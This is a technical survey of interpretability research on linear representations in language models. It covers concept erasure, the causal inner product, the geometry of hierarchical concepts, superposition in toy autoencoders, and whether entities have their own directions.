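LEACE reduced a linear gender classifier to chance with a small edit. RLACE, which trains a projection to erase gender against a classifier trained to detect it, came close but took about 100 times as long. INLP, an older method that repeatedly trains a classifier and removes the direction it finds, did worse. In another experiment on BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions but left some linear information about parts of speech. LEACE removed 17 dimensions and erased all of that information from the data used to fit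 it.

How an erasure method handles correlated features can also change what researchers conclude about a model. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B and measured the loss in bits per byte of text. The loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE, and to 3.24 with SAL, an earlier method that doesn't adjust for correlations between features. A model that used only word frequencies would do better than that, at 2.90. A researcher who had used only SAL would have greatly overestimated how much LLaMA depends on parts of speech.

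### The causal inner product

The methods so far use the ordinary dot product and adjust the directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, instead change which directions count as orthogonal. They start from the last step of a language model, which scores each possible next token $y$ by the dot product of the final activation $\lambda$ with an output vector $\gamma(y)$. Training depends only on these scores, and a change of coordinates can alter the angles between output vectors without changing any score, as with the queries and keys in the second section. Park and colleagues conclude that there is no obvious reason for those angles to be meaningful.

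They distinguish three ideas of what it means to represent a concept linearly:

- Subspace: pairs of words that differ only in the concept differ by parallel vectors, as in "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man".
- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept from the activation.
- Intervention: adding a vector changes the concept without changing others.

At the last layer, the difference between the output vectors for "queen" and "king" is also a reading direction, because its dot product with the activation is the model's log odds of "queen" over "king". The steering vector for gender is a different vector, which has to be perpendicular to the reading directions for capitalization, language and any other concept that can vary independently of gender.

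Park and colleagues connect a concept's reading and steering directions through what they call causal separability. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and English versus French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English versus French and English versus Russian are not, because a word can't be both French and Russian. A causal inner product is any way of measuring angles that makes every pair of causally separable concepts orthogonal. With such an inner product, a concept's reading and steering directions become the same.

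To calculate one, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept says little about the value of another that is separable from it. This leads to

$$\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle_C = \gamma^{\top}\, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, \gamma'$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. It amounts to whitening the output vectors and then taking the ordinary dot product. Their argument allows a whole family of such measures, and they chose this one for convenience.

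They tested it on 27 concepts in LLaMA 2 7B, most of them defined by word pairs from the analogy test of Gladkova and colleagues. For 26 of the concepts, the difference between the two words in a pair had roughly the same direction as the average difference for the other pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. Most pairs of concepts were close to orthogonal under the new measure, apart from clusters of related ones such as the verb endings. They could also use the concept vectors to steer the model. When they added enough of the gender vector after "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

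The six names show how much depends on the assumption about correlation. Applying the same whitening to their activations gives $A$ and $B$ a cosine of +0.5. Adding two names from outside both groups changes the cosine to 0, and adding four instead changes it to −0.17. These values are the same whether the model stores $A$ and $B$ at right angles or 53° apart. In this small example, where nothing else varies, the whitened cosine depends only on how correlated the labels are in the data. A real model has far more features than dimensions, so the model's angle would still have some effect. Still, whitening tends to make concepts orthogonal when they are uncorrelated in the data used for whitening, which here is the vocabulary.

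Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether the measure helps carry concept directions from one language to another. Across 17 models and four language pairs, alignment after whitening beat plain alignment 50.3% of the time. When they replaced the covariance matrix with one that stretched space by the same amounts but in random directions, the figure was 51.0%. So they found no sign that the directions in the covariance matrix carry useful information about meaning, at least for this task. Their test doesn't address whether separable concepts should be orthogonal under the measure.

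### Christians, Catholics and Protestants

The word pairs in the first paper only work for concepts that have a natural opposite, which rules out "is an animal" or "is a Christian". A follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024), gives each concept without an opposite its own vector, with a meaningful length as well as a direction. It then derives how the vector for a general concept should relate to the vectors for its subtypes.

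Take Christianity and three of its branches, with invented numbers. Suppose the whitened vector for "Christian" is (1, 0, 0) and the branches are as follows:

| Concept | Vector | Vector minus "Christian" | Dot product with "Christian" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Protestant | (1, −0.5, 0.87) | (0, −0.5, 0.87) | 1 |
| Orthodox | (1, −0.5, −0.87) | (0, −0.5, −0.87) | 1 |

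Each branch is the "Christian" vector plus an offset, and Park and colleagues show that the offset is orthogonal to the "Christian" vector. This is because steering from Catholic to Protestant shouldn't make the person any more or less Christian, so it must not change the dot product with "Christian".

The three branches also form a triangle, one of the shapes from the second section that Park and colleagues call polytopes and use to represent categories. Buddhism, Christianity and Islam would form another triangle, which should be at right angles to the triangle of Christian branches according to the theory. Park and colleagues tested these predictions on 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy from general to specific. In the output vectors of Google's Gemma 2B, the offsets were close to orthogonal to their parents, as predicted.

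### Random concepts after whitening

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that these results would appear even if the model had learned nothing about hierarchy. They ran the same analysis on categories filled with unrelated objects and found the same orthogonal offsets and polytopes. They found them again when they replaced Gemma's output vectors with random ones.

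Their explanation is that whitening a high-dimensional space makes almost everything almost orthogonal. A made-up category shows why that is enough. Suppose that after whitening, the words "Catholic", "banana" and "Tuesday" have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If we treat them as a category and use their average, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), as its vector, the offset of "Catholic" from the category is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). Its dot product with the category vector is exactly zero. The same is true of the other two words, and the three words form an equilateral triangle.

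Gemma 2B has about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make all of its output vectors orthogonal. But random vectors in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.02, which is close enough to orthogonal for the argument to work approximately.

Golechha and colleagues also found this pattern for emotions, with nearly orthogonal whitened vectors for joy and sadness. They argue that opposites should have a negative cosine instead. This is weaker evidence than the nonsense categories provide, because a model could store two mutually exclusive concepts along orthogonal directions, as in the earlier example of red, green and blue. The difference between the two vectors would still separate the concepts.

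Lee and colleagues trace how the argument continued. In response to an early version of the criticism, Park and colleagues pointed to the cosine between an offset, such as "mammal" minus "animal", and the parent, "animal". It was close to zero for true parents but not for random ones. Lee and colleagues reply that this contrast is nearly automatic. If $v$ is the vector for "mammal" and $r$ is a random vector orthogonal to it, then

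$$(v - r) \cdot r = -\lVert r \rVert^2$$

which can't be zero. When the two vectors have the same length, the cosine is about −0.71. Passing the test therefore shows only that the "mammal" vector has more in common with the "animal" vector than with a random one. That is hardly surprising, since words for mammals are among the words used to compute the vector for "animal".

A nonsense category is a better control because it includes its own members, as a real category does, and it also passes the test. So the orthogonal offsets are not good evidence that Gemma organizes concepts by hierarchy. A fair test on religions would check whether the offsets for Catholics and Protestants differ clearly from those for random word groups of the same size.

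Hierarchy does seem to affect the output vectors, though. In their study of family trees of words, Nava and Wyart compared the principal components of Gemma's vectors with the coarse-to-fine pattern that their theory predicted. The match was substantially better than with shuffled words, both with and without whitening, so whitening alone can't explain it.

However, they don't take it as evidence for a special mechanism. Their theory assumes only that words closer together in the hierarchy appear near each other in text more often. For example, "tree" appears near "plant" more often than near "organism". Vectors computed from this assumption alone also had offsets that were nearly, but not exactly, orthogonal to their parents. For religions, the geometry could therefore arise because "Catholic" often appears near "Christian", whether or not the model uses the fact that all Catholics are Christians.

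### Hierarchy in intermediate layers

Park and colleagues' theory covers only the last layer, and their method needs concepts that correspond to single tokens, which excludes most people's full names. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) looks for hierarchy in the middle layers instead. Its examples include chains such as Babe Ruth, baseball player and athlete. Sakata and colleagues adapted the linear maps of Hernandez and colleagues, fitting a separate map for each level of the hierarchy and each subject area, then inverted the maps to get a direction for each parent concept. They did not whiten the activations with the covariance of the output vectors.

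The data on people covered 224 individuals, 35 professions and six broader groups, and the researchers kept only facts the model already got right. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the correct parent 89% of the time. Subtracting the old parent's direction and adding a new parent's made the new parent more likely than the old one 65% of the time. For example, the edit changed Hank Aaron from a baseball player to a soccer player but failed to change LeBron James to a tennis player.

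Directions from a simple average of the members' activations did much worse, with 47% accuracy and 10% success at changing the answer. The better method's accuracy is also well above the 49% that Hernandez and colleagues found for occupations in GPT-J, but Sakata and colleagues' method only has to choose among the parents in the dataset, while Hernandez and colleagues' method had to match the model's top token out of the whole vocabulary.

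Editing along a direction that reads a concept well did not always change the model's answers. On examples that all four models in the study answered correctly, accuracy for people in Qwen3 14B was 85%, but the edits succeeded only 25% of the time. When the researchers trained the maps on one subject area, such as places, and used them on another, accuracy often stayed fairly high, but the edits succeeded far less often.

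The hierarchy information was concentrated in about 150 to 250 of the models' 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions, and different subject areas used different subspaces. Concepts were arranged similarly across these subspaces, and the arrangements of two hierarchies were more alike than those of a hierarchy and ordinary nouns from reviews or programming questions. This is evidence of some shared structure in the middle layers. But Sakata and colleagues did not test whether a child's offset is orthogonal to its parent in those layers, so their results don't answer Golechha and colleagues' criticism.

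## How networks arrange correlated features when dimensions are scarce

The directions a network learns for two features may not be at right angles, although a researcher who orthogonalizes them assumes they should be. When there are more features than dimensions, how often features occur together largely determines which directions overlap. Most of the evidence comes from small networks in which researchers chose the features themselves, so they know the true directions.

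### The 2022 toy model

The network that Elhage and colleagues studied compresses a list $x$ of $d$ feature values into $m$ numbers, where $m$ is smaller than $d$, and then tries to rebuild the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

Column $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. Multiplying by $W^{\top}$ takes the dot product of $h$ with every direction, so each feature is written and read along the same direction. The list $b$ holds one adjustable constant per feature, and the ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the squared error of $x'$, weighted by the importance $I_i$ of each feature. In the data, each feature is usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1.

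Without the ReLU, and with independent features, the loss behaves like a sum of two terms:

$$\sum_i I_i\left(1 - \lVert W_i\rVert^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

The first term shrinks as the network represents more features at full length. The second is the penalty for interference, and without a ReLU it is large enough that storing more than $m$ features never reduces the loss. The ReLU reduces this penalty. If only feature $i$ is active and $W_j$ has a negative dot product with $W_i$, the reading for feature $j$ is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero, the correct value for an inactive feature. A negative constant in $b$ lets the ReLU remove small positive interference too.

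How a network arranges features depends on how sparse they are, meaning how often they are zero. Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features and two dimensions. When the features were never zero, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

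With 400 equally important, independent features and 30 dimensions, the features split into small groups, each forming a regular shape such as an opposite pair, a triangle, a tetrahedron or a pentagon. The groups occupied orthogonal subspaces, so they did not interfere with one another. Each feature gets half a dimension in an opposite pair, two-thirds in a triangle and two-fifths in a pentagon. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Spectral Superposition* that shapes like these follow once such a network has used up its capacity. They analyze the matrix $WW^{\top}$, which does not depend on the order of the features. In a network at capacity, each feature lies in a single eigenspace of this matrix, a subspace that the matrix stretches evenly, and interferes only with features in the same eigenspace. Each feature's share of a dimension is the inverse of the stretch factor, which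 is 2 for a pair and 3/2 for a triangle.

These arrangements work only if features are rarely active together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives the example of three unit vectors at 120° to each other. The ReLU recovers any one of them perfectly when it is active alone, but if all three are equally active they sum to zero, and no decoder could distinguish them from an empty input. The exact shapes may also be peculiar to this model, as Elhage and colleagues suspected. A related model with a different loss forms one large overlapping block instead of small polytopes.

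### Features that come in pairs

Elhage and colleagues made features correlated by switching them on and off in pairs. With two pairs and two dimensions, the network put the members of each pair at right angles, so they didn't interfere when both were active. With three pairs, that was no longer possible, so the six features formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. Each member then raised the other's reading instead of lowering it.

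One of the three pairs had merged when the features were active more than about 5% of the time, and all three had merged by about 25%. When features $a$ and $b$ merge, the network stores only $(a + b)/\sqrt{2}$, which shows that the pair is present but not how $a$ and $b$ differ.

Features that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions, like the two features that shared one dimension in the second section. Because they were never present at the same time, they never cancelled each other out.

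In a larger network with ten dimensions and two sets of ten correlated features, the features within each set were almost orthogonal to one another, while the two sets overlapped. Taken at face value, this suggests that the directions for the apostles Peter and Andrew should be orthogonal, and that the directions for apostles should overlap with those for unrelated concepts.

Correlations also make the arrangement more repeatable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports how similar the angles between features were across ten separately trained networks, with 1 meaning identical. With six features in two dimensions, the average similarity was 0.18 for uncorrelated features, 0.47 for features correlated in pairs and 0.92 for features correlated across the whole set. With 90 features in 30 dimensions, the figures were 0.17, 0.25 and 0.80.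 This suggests that when features are uncorrelated, which ones overlap is mostly due to chance in training.

### Interference that helps

Related features in language models often cluster together rather than forming small polytopes, which is odd if interference is only noise. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) argues that the 2022 picture is incomplete because its features were mostly independent, and the correlated ones came only in simple sets. In real text, many features vary together, and a network can use one as evidence for another.

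Suppose a network has two dimensions to represent three words, "Peter", "Paul" and "Ringo", and that gospels contain "Peter" and "Paul", music reviews contain "Paul" and "Ringo", and all other texts contain none of the three. The network could use three unit vectors 120° apart, forming an equilateral triangle. It could also give each vector a length of 0.82 and place "Peter" at 0°, "Paul" at 60° and "Ringo" at 120°. In this second arrangement, the dot product of each vector with itself is 2/3. It is 1/3 between "Paul" and either of the others, and −1/3 between "Peter" and "Ringo". The table shows the readings for Peter, Paul and Ringo, in that order, after a ReLU with $b = 0$.

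| Words in the text | Triangle | 0°, 60° and 120° |
|---|---|---|
| Peter and Paul | ½, ½, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Paul and Ringo | 0, ½, ½ | 0, 1, 1 |
| Paul alone | 0, 1, 0 | ⅓, ⅔, ⅓ |

The triangle gives correct readings when a word appears alone, which never happens in these texts, while the other arrangement gives correct readings for every text that occurs. In a gospel, for example, "Peter" contributes two-thirds of the reading for "Peter", and "Paul" contributes the remaining third. "Paul" also adds a third to the reading for "Ringo", but "Peter" subtracts a third, leaving it at zero.

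Prieto and colleagues derive the general rule. Before the bias and the ReLU, the reading for feature $i$, with value $f_i$ and direction $w_i$, is

$$\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \mathcal{I}_i, \qquad \mathcal{I}_i = \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j$$

where the first term is the feature's own signal and $\mathcal{I}_i$ is the interference. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the residual, meaning the true value minus the reading, then rearranging gives

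$$\mathcal{I}_i = \left(1 - \lVert w_i\rVert^2\right) f_i - \varepsilon_i$$

This accounting is informative only when the residual is small. An autoencoder without a ReLU does best by projecting the data onto their top $m$ principal components. If the data vary in no more than $m$ directions, the projection loses nothing and $\varepsilon_i$ is zero. The interference is then a fixed share of the signal (one-third in the example). It appears only when the feature is present, and it brings the reading up to exactly the true value.

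Real text is only approximately low-rank, meaning that most but not all of its variation fits into a few directions. The average squared residual, summed over the features, equals the variance outside the top $m$ components. This remaining variance can still produce false positives, which a ReLU with a negative bias can suppress, so the same network can use both the low-rank structure and the ReLU.

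Weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, favors the low-rank solution. If the network relies on the ReLU to filter interference, each feature needs a direction of length about 1 to preserve its signal, so the squared lengths add up to about $d$ for $d$ features. For a projection onto $m$ dimensions, the total is exactly $m$. These totals are 3 and 2 in the example, and would be 10,000 and 1,000 for 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions. This comparison assumes that the filtering network stores every word, but it could also reduce its weight penalty by ignoring rare ones.

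### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

To test this on real correlations, Prieto and colleagues trained the 2022 autoencoder on data from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out prepositions and common words such as "the". Each sample is a list of 10,000 zeros and ones that records which of these words appear in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They used 1,621,198 samples for training and another 180,133 for testing. Each feature is a word, so the features are known in advance, and their correlations are those of ordinary writing.

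The first, simpler test used 12 artificial features that stood for the months of the year. Features for neighboring months were likely to be active together, while those for distant months were not. An autoencoder without a ReLU kept this circular structure as the number of dimensions, $m$, varied. With a ReLU, the arrangement depended on $m$. The features formed a circle when $m$ was below 6 and opposite pairs when it was from 6 up to 10. Six dimensions are just enough to give each of the six pairs its own axis. At $m = 12$, every feature had its own dimension.

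On the Wikipedia data, an autoencoder with 200 dimensions grouped words by subject, such as sports or proper names, and split the science words into separate clusters for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but came back when the researchers added weight decay, as the argument about weights predicts. Plots of this kind can exaggerate clusters, but these clusters appeared with three different plotting methods.

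A network can place a word near related words without representing it accurately. Words that the network reconstructed badly, with an $R^2$ below 0.3, still clustered by meaning. For example, the network may place "oncology" among the medical words because it often appears with them, yet fail to distinguish a text containing "oncology" from one containing another medical word.

The months formed a circle both in the data and in the directions learned by an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions. "Christmas" lay near "December", which helped reconstruct it, and the contributions of all 12 months together nearly canceled. A linear decoder recovered the months with an $R^2$ of 0.98 even though no two of them were orthogonal. Engels and colleagues had earlier found such circles in language models. Prieto and colleagues also saw a circle and clusters in a two-layer transformer trained to report which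 words had appeared so far, so the result isn't limited to autoencoders.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle of months mathematically. They assume that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the time between them. The main components of the word vectors are then sines and cosines of the time of year, and the first pair traces a circle. The circle remained even when they removed every sentence that named two months. Their explanation is that the season affects many other words, so "January" and "February" still have neighbors in common, perhaps "snow" and "winter".

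Prieto and colleagues examined the word "Beatles", which, like the surnames of the band members, was too rare to get a nearly independent dimension. The network barely reconstructed any of these words when it appeared alone in the input, but in real passages the $R^2$ was above 0.5. The other words in the passage improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the test samples that contained it. When those other words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU kept the network's output for "Beatles" low.

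The network stored words differently depending on their frequency. In a model with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to an $R^2$ of at least 0.5, while another 4,073 needed a non-linear decoder. As the number of dimensions grew, the months became nearly orthogonal while the rarer Roman numerals still overlapped in numerical order. The angle between two features therefore depends on their frequency and the model's size, as well as on how they are related.

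### Geometry that doesn't come from correlations

Co-occurrence can't explain every circle or map. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict which of eight compass directions leads from one American city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no cities were correlated, but the network still learned a map. A linear probe predicted the coordinates of cities it wasn't trained on with an $R^2$ of 0.98.

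They explain this by distinguishing two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature records whether something is there, such as the word "cat". A value-coding feature stores a number that the network needs for a calculation, such as a longitude or the cosine of an angle. Subtracting coordinates is an easy way to compare two cities, so training on this task favors arranging them as a map. The network used these coordinates. Its accuracy was 98% originally, 93% when everything except the coordinates was blanked out, and 22% when the coordinates were removed. A network trained to add numbers modulo 113 gave a similar result with sines and cosines.

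The geometry of presence-coding features is a by-product of correlations and limited space and should fade as the model gets larger, while the geometry of value-coding features is part of the computation and should remain. Value-coding also conflicts with the second section's idea that scaling a vector changes a feature's intensity, because doubling a longitude gives a different place, not more of the same one. "Is an apostle" and "is a Beatle" look like presence-coding features, so the angle between them probably has no function of its own.

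### How many features fit

Garg and colleagues also calculate how many dimensions a network needs to store features in superposition and still read them. They require a dot product to recover every feature's value to within a fixed error, whichever $k$ of the $d$ features are active. (They use $d$ for dimensions and $m$ for features, the reverse of the notation here.) The last column of the table is calculated for $k = 10$ and a million features, with natural logarithms and constants omitted.

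| Requirement | Dimensions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear reading: this many are enough | $k^2 \log d$ | 1,380 |
| Linear reading: at least this many | $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{d}{k}$ | 500 |
| Non-linear decoding: this many are enough | $k \log\frac{d}{k}$ | 115 |

The non-linear decoder in the last row searches for the feature values with the smallest total size that would produce the activation. With 100 active features instead of 10, the figure for linear reading in the first row rises a hundredfold, to about 138,000, while the figure for non-linear decoding rises only to about 920. The total number of features matters far less, since raising it from a million to a trillion only doubles the figure for linear reading.

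The number of dimensions needed grows with $k^2$ because interference between active features adds up. If $k$ features are active, keeping the cosine between every pair of directions below $\varepsilon/k$ is enough to keep the total error below $\varepsilon$. For $d$ random directions in $m$ dimensions, all pairwise cosines fall below $\mu$ once $m$ is around $(\log d)/\mu^2$. Setting $\mu = \varepsilon/k$ makes $m$ scale as $k^2 \log d$ for fixed $\varepsilon$.

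It is harder to prove that no other design does much better, because features may be read along different directions from those used to write them. Garg and colleagues show that with too few dimensions, every large enough set of features contains a pair that interferes by more than $\varepsilon/k$. Some feature therefore has at least $2k$ others interfering with it. At least $k$ of those either all raise its reading or all lower it, so activating just those $k$ makes the error too large.

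Constants matter a great deal in practice. With ten active features and an allowed error of 0.5, the random construction would need about 22,000 dimensions to represent a million features, several times the 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. But that requirement covers the worst possible combination of features. The interference from ten random directions in 4,096 dimensions is typically only about 0.05.

Garg and colleagues prove that adding a bias and a ReLU to each reading reduces the number of dimensions required by at most a constant factor, yet the ReLU is what allows the toy model to store extra features. These results are compatible because the theorem covers the worst case, with no failures allowed, while the toy model only has to be accurate on average. It can therefore fail on rare combinations, such as when both members of an opposite pair are active.

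However a network reads its features, there is a minimum to how much the writing directions overlap. For $d$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions, the average squared cosine between pairs is at least

$$\frac{d - m}{m(d - 1)}$$

The sum of squared cosines across all pairs of features has a minimum. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, that minimum corresponds to a typical cosine of only about 0.016, positive or negative. A network already at the minimum can make some pairs more orthogonal only by making others less so, and correlations between features affect which pairs those are.

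### Where the apostles and the Beatles would go

Based on the bag-of-words results, Lennon's direction should be near McCartney's and near those of words like "album", while Peter's should be near "disciples". "John" and "Paul" should lie between the two clusters, as "Paul" does at 60° in the three-word example. Removing every sentence that names both Lennon and McCartney probably wouldn't separate their directions, for the same reason that the circle of months survived.

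It is less clear how the two group directions should relate. The toy model puts features that never occur together in opposite directions, and apostles and Beatles rarely appear in the same passage. But apostles also rarely appear with chess openings or tax law, so there is no clear reason for the Beatles to be their opposite. The shared names are also evidence against this arrangement. If the directions were exactly opposite, they would cancel when "Paul" appears without context, and the name would seem to belong to neither group. On the other hand, "Peter" and "Ringo" have a cosine of −0.5 in the three-word example because they share "Paul", and each has to cancel the false evidence that "Paul" gives for the other.

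These considerations don't settle the sign of the angle, and both effects may be slight in a model with thousands of dimensions. If correlations determine the angle, it should be similar in separately trained models. An angle that varies between training runs is more likely to result from what Ivanov and colleagues call incidental interference, which comes from packing unrelated features into the same space.

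The prediction about reading the features is firmer. If a language model stores "is a Beatle" as the autoencoder stored "Beatles", a dot product will recover the feature better from a passage about music than from the name alone, because the features for guitars, albums and Liverpool add to the result. A probe might then give a fairly high score to a text about another Liverpool band. The effect may not carry over to language models, because Prieto and colleagues describe their setup as deliberately simple, and their autoencoder lists the words in a passage while a language model predicts the next token. Comparing a probe's scores for "Ringo Starr" alone, in a concert review and in a shopping list would show whether it does.

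## Whether an entity has a direction apart from its attributes

The apostles direction and the Beatles direction each stand for a property that several people share. A model could represent Paul McCartney entirely as a sum of vectors for shared properties such as "Beatle", "bassist" and "British", or it could also add a vector specific to him.

A successful probe for "is Paul McCartney" doesn't settle which. Suppose the three properties have orthogonal unit vectors and the model has no vector for McCartney himself:

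| Person | Beatle, bassist, British | Dot product with (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Paul McCartney | (1, 1, 1) | 3 |
| John Lennon | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |
| Sting | (0, 1, 1) | 2 |
| Stuart Sutcliffe | (1, 1, 1) | 3 |

A probe with a threshold of 2.5 distinguishes McCartney from Lennon and Sting, but not from Sutcliffe, who played bass in the Beatles before McCartney did and so has the same activation. More attributes would separate the two men, and a real model can represent many more than three.

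### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

A model might use both kinds of feature, the entity and its attributes. Lucius Bushnaq, one of the critics of the whitening results described earlier, built a hypothetical example to show that this breaks an assumption many researchers make without noticing. They assume that if each feature is a single number and a dot product can recover it, the activation must be the sum of all the features. That doesn't follow. Bushnaq's imaginary model goes as follows:

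1. It has features for 1,000 animals, such as "elephant" and "parrot", and only a few are active at once.
2. All 1,000 directions lie in a subspace of 50 dimensions.
3. Fifty attribute directions, such as size and furriness, span the same subspace. Each animal is therefore also a particular setting of the 50 attributes.
4. Some later circuits (parts of the network that carry out one computation) read the animal directions, for example to look up facts about elephants. Others read the attribute directions, for example to infer that a furry animal in the room could set off someone's allergies. The size direction may even serve for houses and economies.

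The model uses all 1,050 features, and a dot product can read each of them. The animal features alone add up to the activation, and so do the attribute features alone. Adding all 1,050 gives double the activation, because it counts everything twice.

A two-dimensional example shows this. Let the direction for size be $(1, 0)$, for furriness $(0, 1)$ and for "elephant" $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is large and not furry. In a text about an elephant, the activation is $(0.8, -0.6)$, so the readings are 1 for "elephant", 0.8 for size and −0.6 for furriness. The elephant term contributes $(0.8, -0.6)$, and the two attribute terms together contribute another $(0.8, -0.6)$. The total is $(1.6, -1.2)$, twice the activation.

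A dictionary with all 1,050 entries would rebuild the activation correctly if every coefficient were halved, but the coefficients would no longer match the values that the circuits read. In a diagram based on this dictionary, a circuit that reads only "elephant" would get half its input from the elephant entry and half from the 50 attributes, and a circuit that reads only size would seem to depend on a thousand animals. Leaving out either the animals or the attributes doesn't help much, because it simplifies the diagram for some circuits and complicates it for others.

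As the second section defines the terms, every feature here is linearly accessible, but the full set is not linearly represented. Bushnaq guesses that such arrangements are common, because a language model contains many circuits and there is little reason for them to share one set of directions. This is plausible but not based on measurement.

The readings are also approximate, since 1,000 directions can't all be orthogonal in 50 dimensions. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about $\pm 1/\sqrt{50}$, or ±0.14, so a text about a parrot gives a reading for "elephant" of around ±0.14 instead of 0. The closest pair among 1,000 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.6, and the directions for similar animals would be closer still if they were built from real attributes.

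### Tiny, furry, pink elephants

A researcher who writes as chanind objected that this model has no real elephant direction, because "elephant" is only a name for attributes that usually occur together. With a true elephant direction, the model could change the attributes and still represent an elephant. For example, it could represent a tiny, furry, pink elephant with no trunk and distinguish it from a tiny, furry, pink rabbit. To do this, it needs a label for each animal that is nearly orthogonal to all the attributes. The same problem arises with people, such as McCartney and Sutcliffe.

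Bushnaq replied that the model can represent a tiny elephant by adding the "tiny" direction to the "elephant" direction. This changes the reading for "elephant" by only about 0.14, so circuits that look up facts about elephants still work. A few more attributes do little harm, but the errors add up, and seven attributes would typically shift the reading by 0.37. Bushnaq concedes that the model can't set all 50 attributes freely, but any scheme that packs many features into few dimensions has a similar limit. Oddly, "cute rabbit" has a higher reading for "cute" than either "cute" or "rabbit" alone, because the rabbit vector already contains some cuteness.

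The two disagree partly about what makes something a feature. For chanind, a feature must be able to vary separately from the others, while Bushnaq requires only that some circuit reads it. Bushnaq argues that describing an elephant circuit as 50 attribute readings would be accurate but no more helpful than describing it neuron by neuron. But chanind seems to be right about the rabbit. If two animals have exactly the same attributes, they produce the same activation, and no circuit that reads only that activation can tell them apart.

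Bushnaq also offered a compromise in which each animal has 50 attribute dimensions and 50 randomly filled dimensions that act as a label. As chanind pointed out, a dictionary of labels and attributes can then rebuild the activation without counting anything twice. A circuit that reads only the label will look simple in this dictionary, but one that reads the whole elephant vector will still appear to have 51 inputs.

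Another participant in the discussion proposed testing this by fine-tuning the model on a new fact about animals, such as whether their names score well in Scrabble. If "elephant" is only a sum of attributes, old circuits will still read "grey and big and mammal", while new ones will read "grey and big and mammal and high-scoring". If the model has a separate label for elephants, old and new circuits will both use it. Bushnaq answered that an ordinary elephant direction could also rotate a little during fine-tuning while old circuits kept reading the old direction, so a mismatch would not prove that "elephant" is only a sum of attributes. A more telling test would measure what the old and new reading directions have in common once all the attributes are removed. Nobody in the discussion reported trying this.

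### Features of the activations and features of the model

The animals example fits into a wider argument by researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. Methods such as PCA and sparse autoencoders usually search one layer's activations for patterns that describe them compactly. The researchers call these patterns features of the activations. They may not match the features of the model, which are the variables that the model's later computations use.

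Suppose a network receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, that always fall on a complicated curve in its data, but it treats them as unrelated. Anyone who studies its activations will find the curve and may think it important, even though the network doesn't use it. The world has many such regularities, and many of them will show up in a language model's activations whether or not the model has learned them.

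A model can also use a direction that PCA misses. Suppose a layer of ten neurons approximates $x^2$, and the next layer reads one weighted sum of their activations. The weights define a single direction in the ten-dimensional activation space. The activations' variance doesn't distinguish this direction from others, so PCA will probably miss it. The gradient of the output with respect to the activations points along it, because that gradient depends on the next layer's weights. An autoencoder can also learn "blue square" as one feature when the model uses "blue" and "square" separately, which the next section discusses.

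Critics of this argument made three good points. Researchers can change a candidate feature and see whether the output changes, which should expose a curve that the network ignores. Knowing that a model represents "red" and "square" is useful even if the model divides them up differently. And no one can tell from the weights alone what a circuit is about, since the same weights could be harmless on one kind of input and dangerous on another.

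The Apollo researchers replied that individual neurons also contain all the information, divided up differently, yet few people find them easy to interpret. They accept that this argument is not conclusive, but it does establish that a tidy description of the activations isn't enough. If activations at "McCartney" form their own cluster, they differ from activations at other names, but it doesn't follow that any circuit reads "is McCartney".

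Bushnaq's suggested way out was to take the weights apart first and then see which directions the pieces read and write. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this for a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

Each piece takes the dot product of the activation with $V_c$ and writes that multiple of $U_c$. The pieces have to add up to the weights, but the directions they read don't have to add up to the activation, so one piece could read "elephant" and another "size" without double counting. Training favors pieces where only a few are needed on any one input, and requires that removing any combination of the others leaves the output nearly unchanged.

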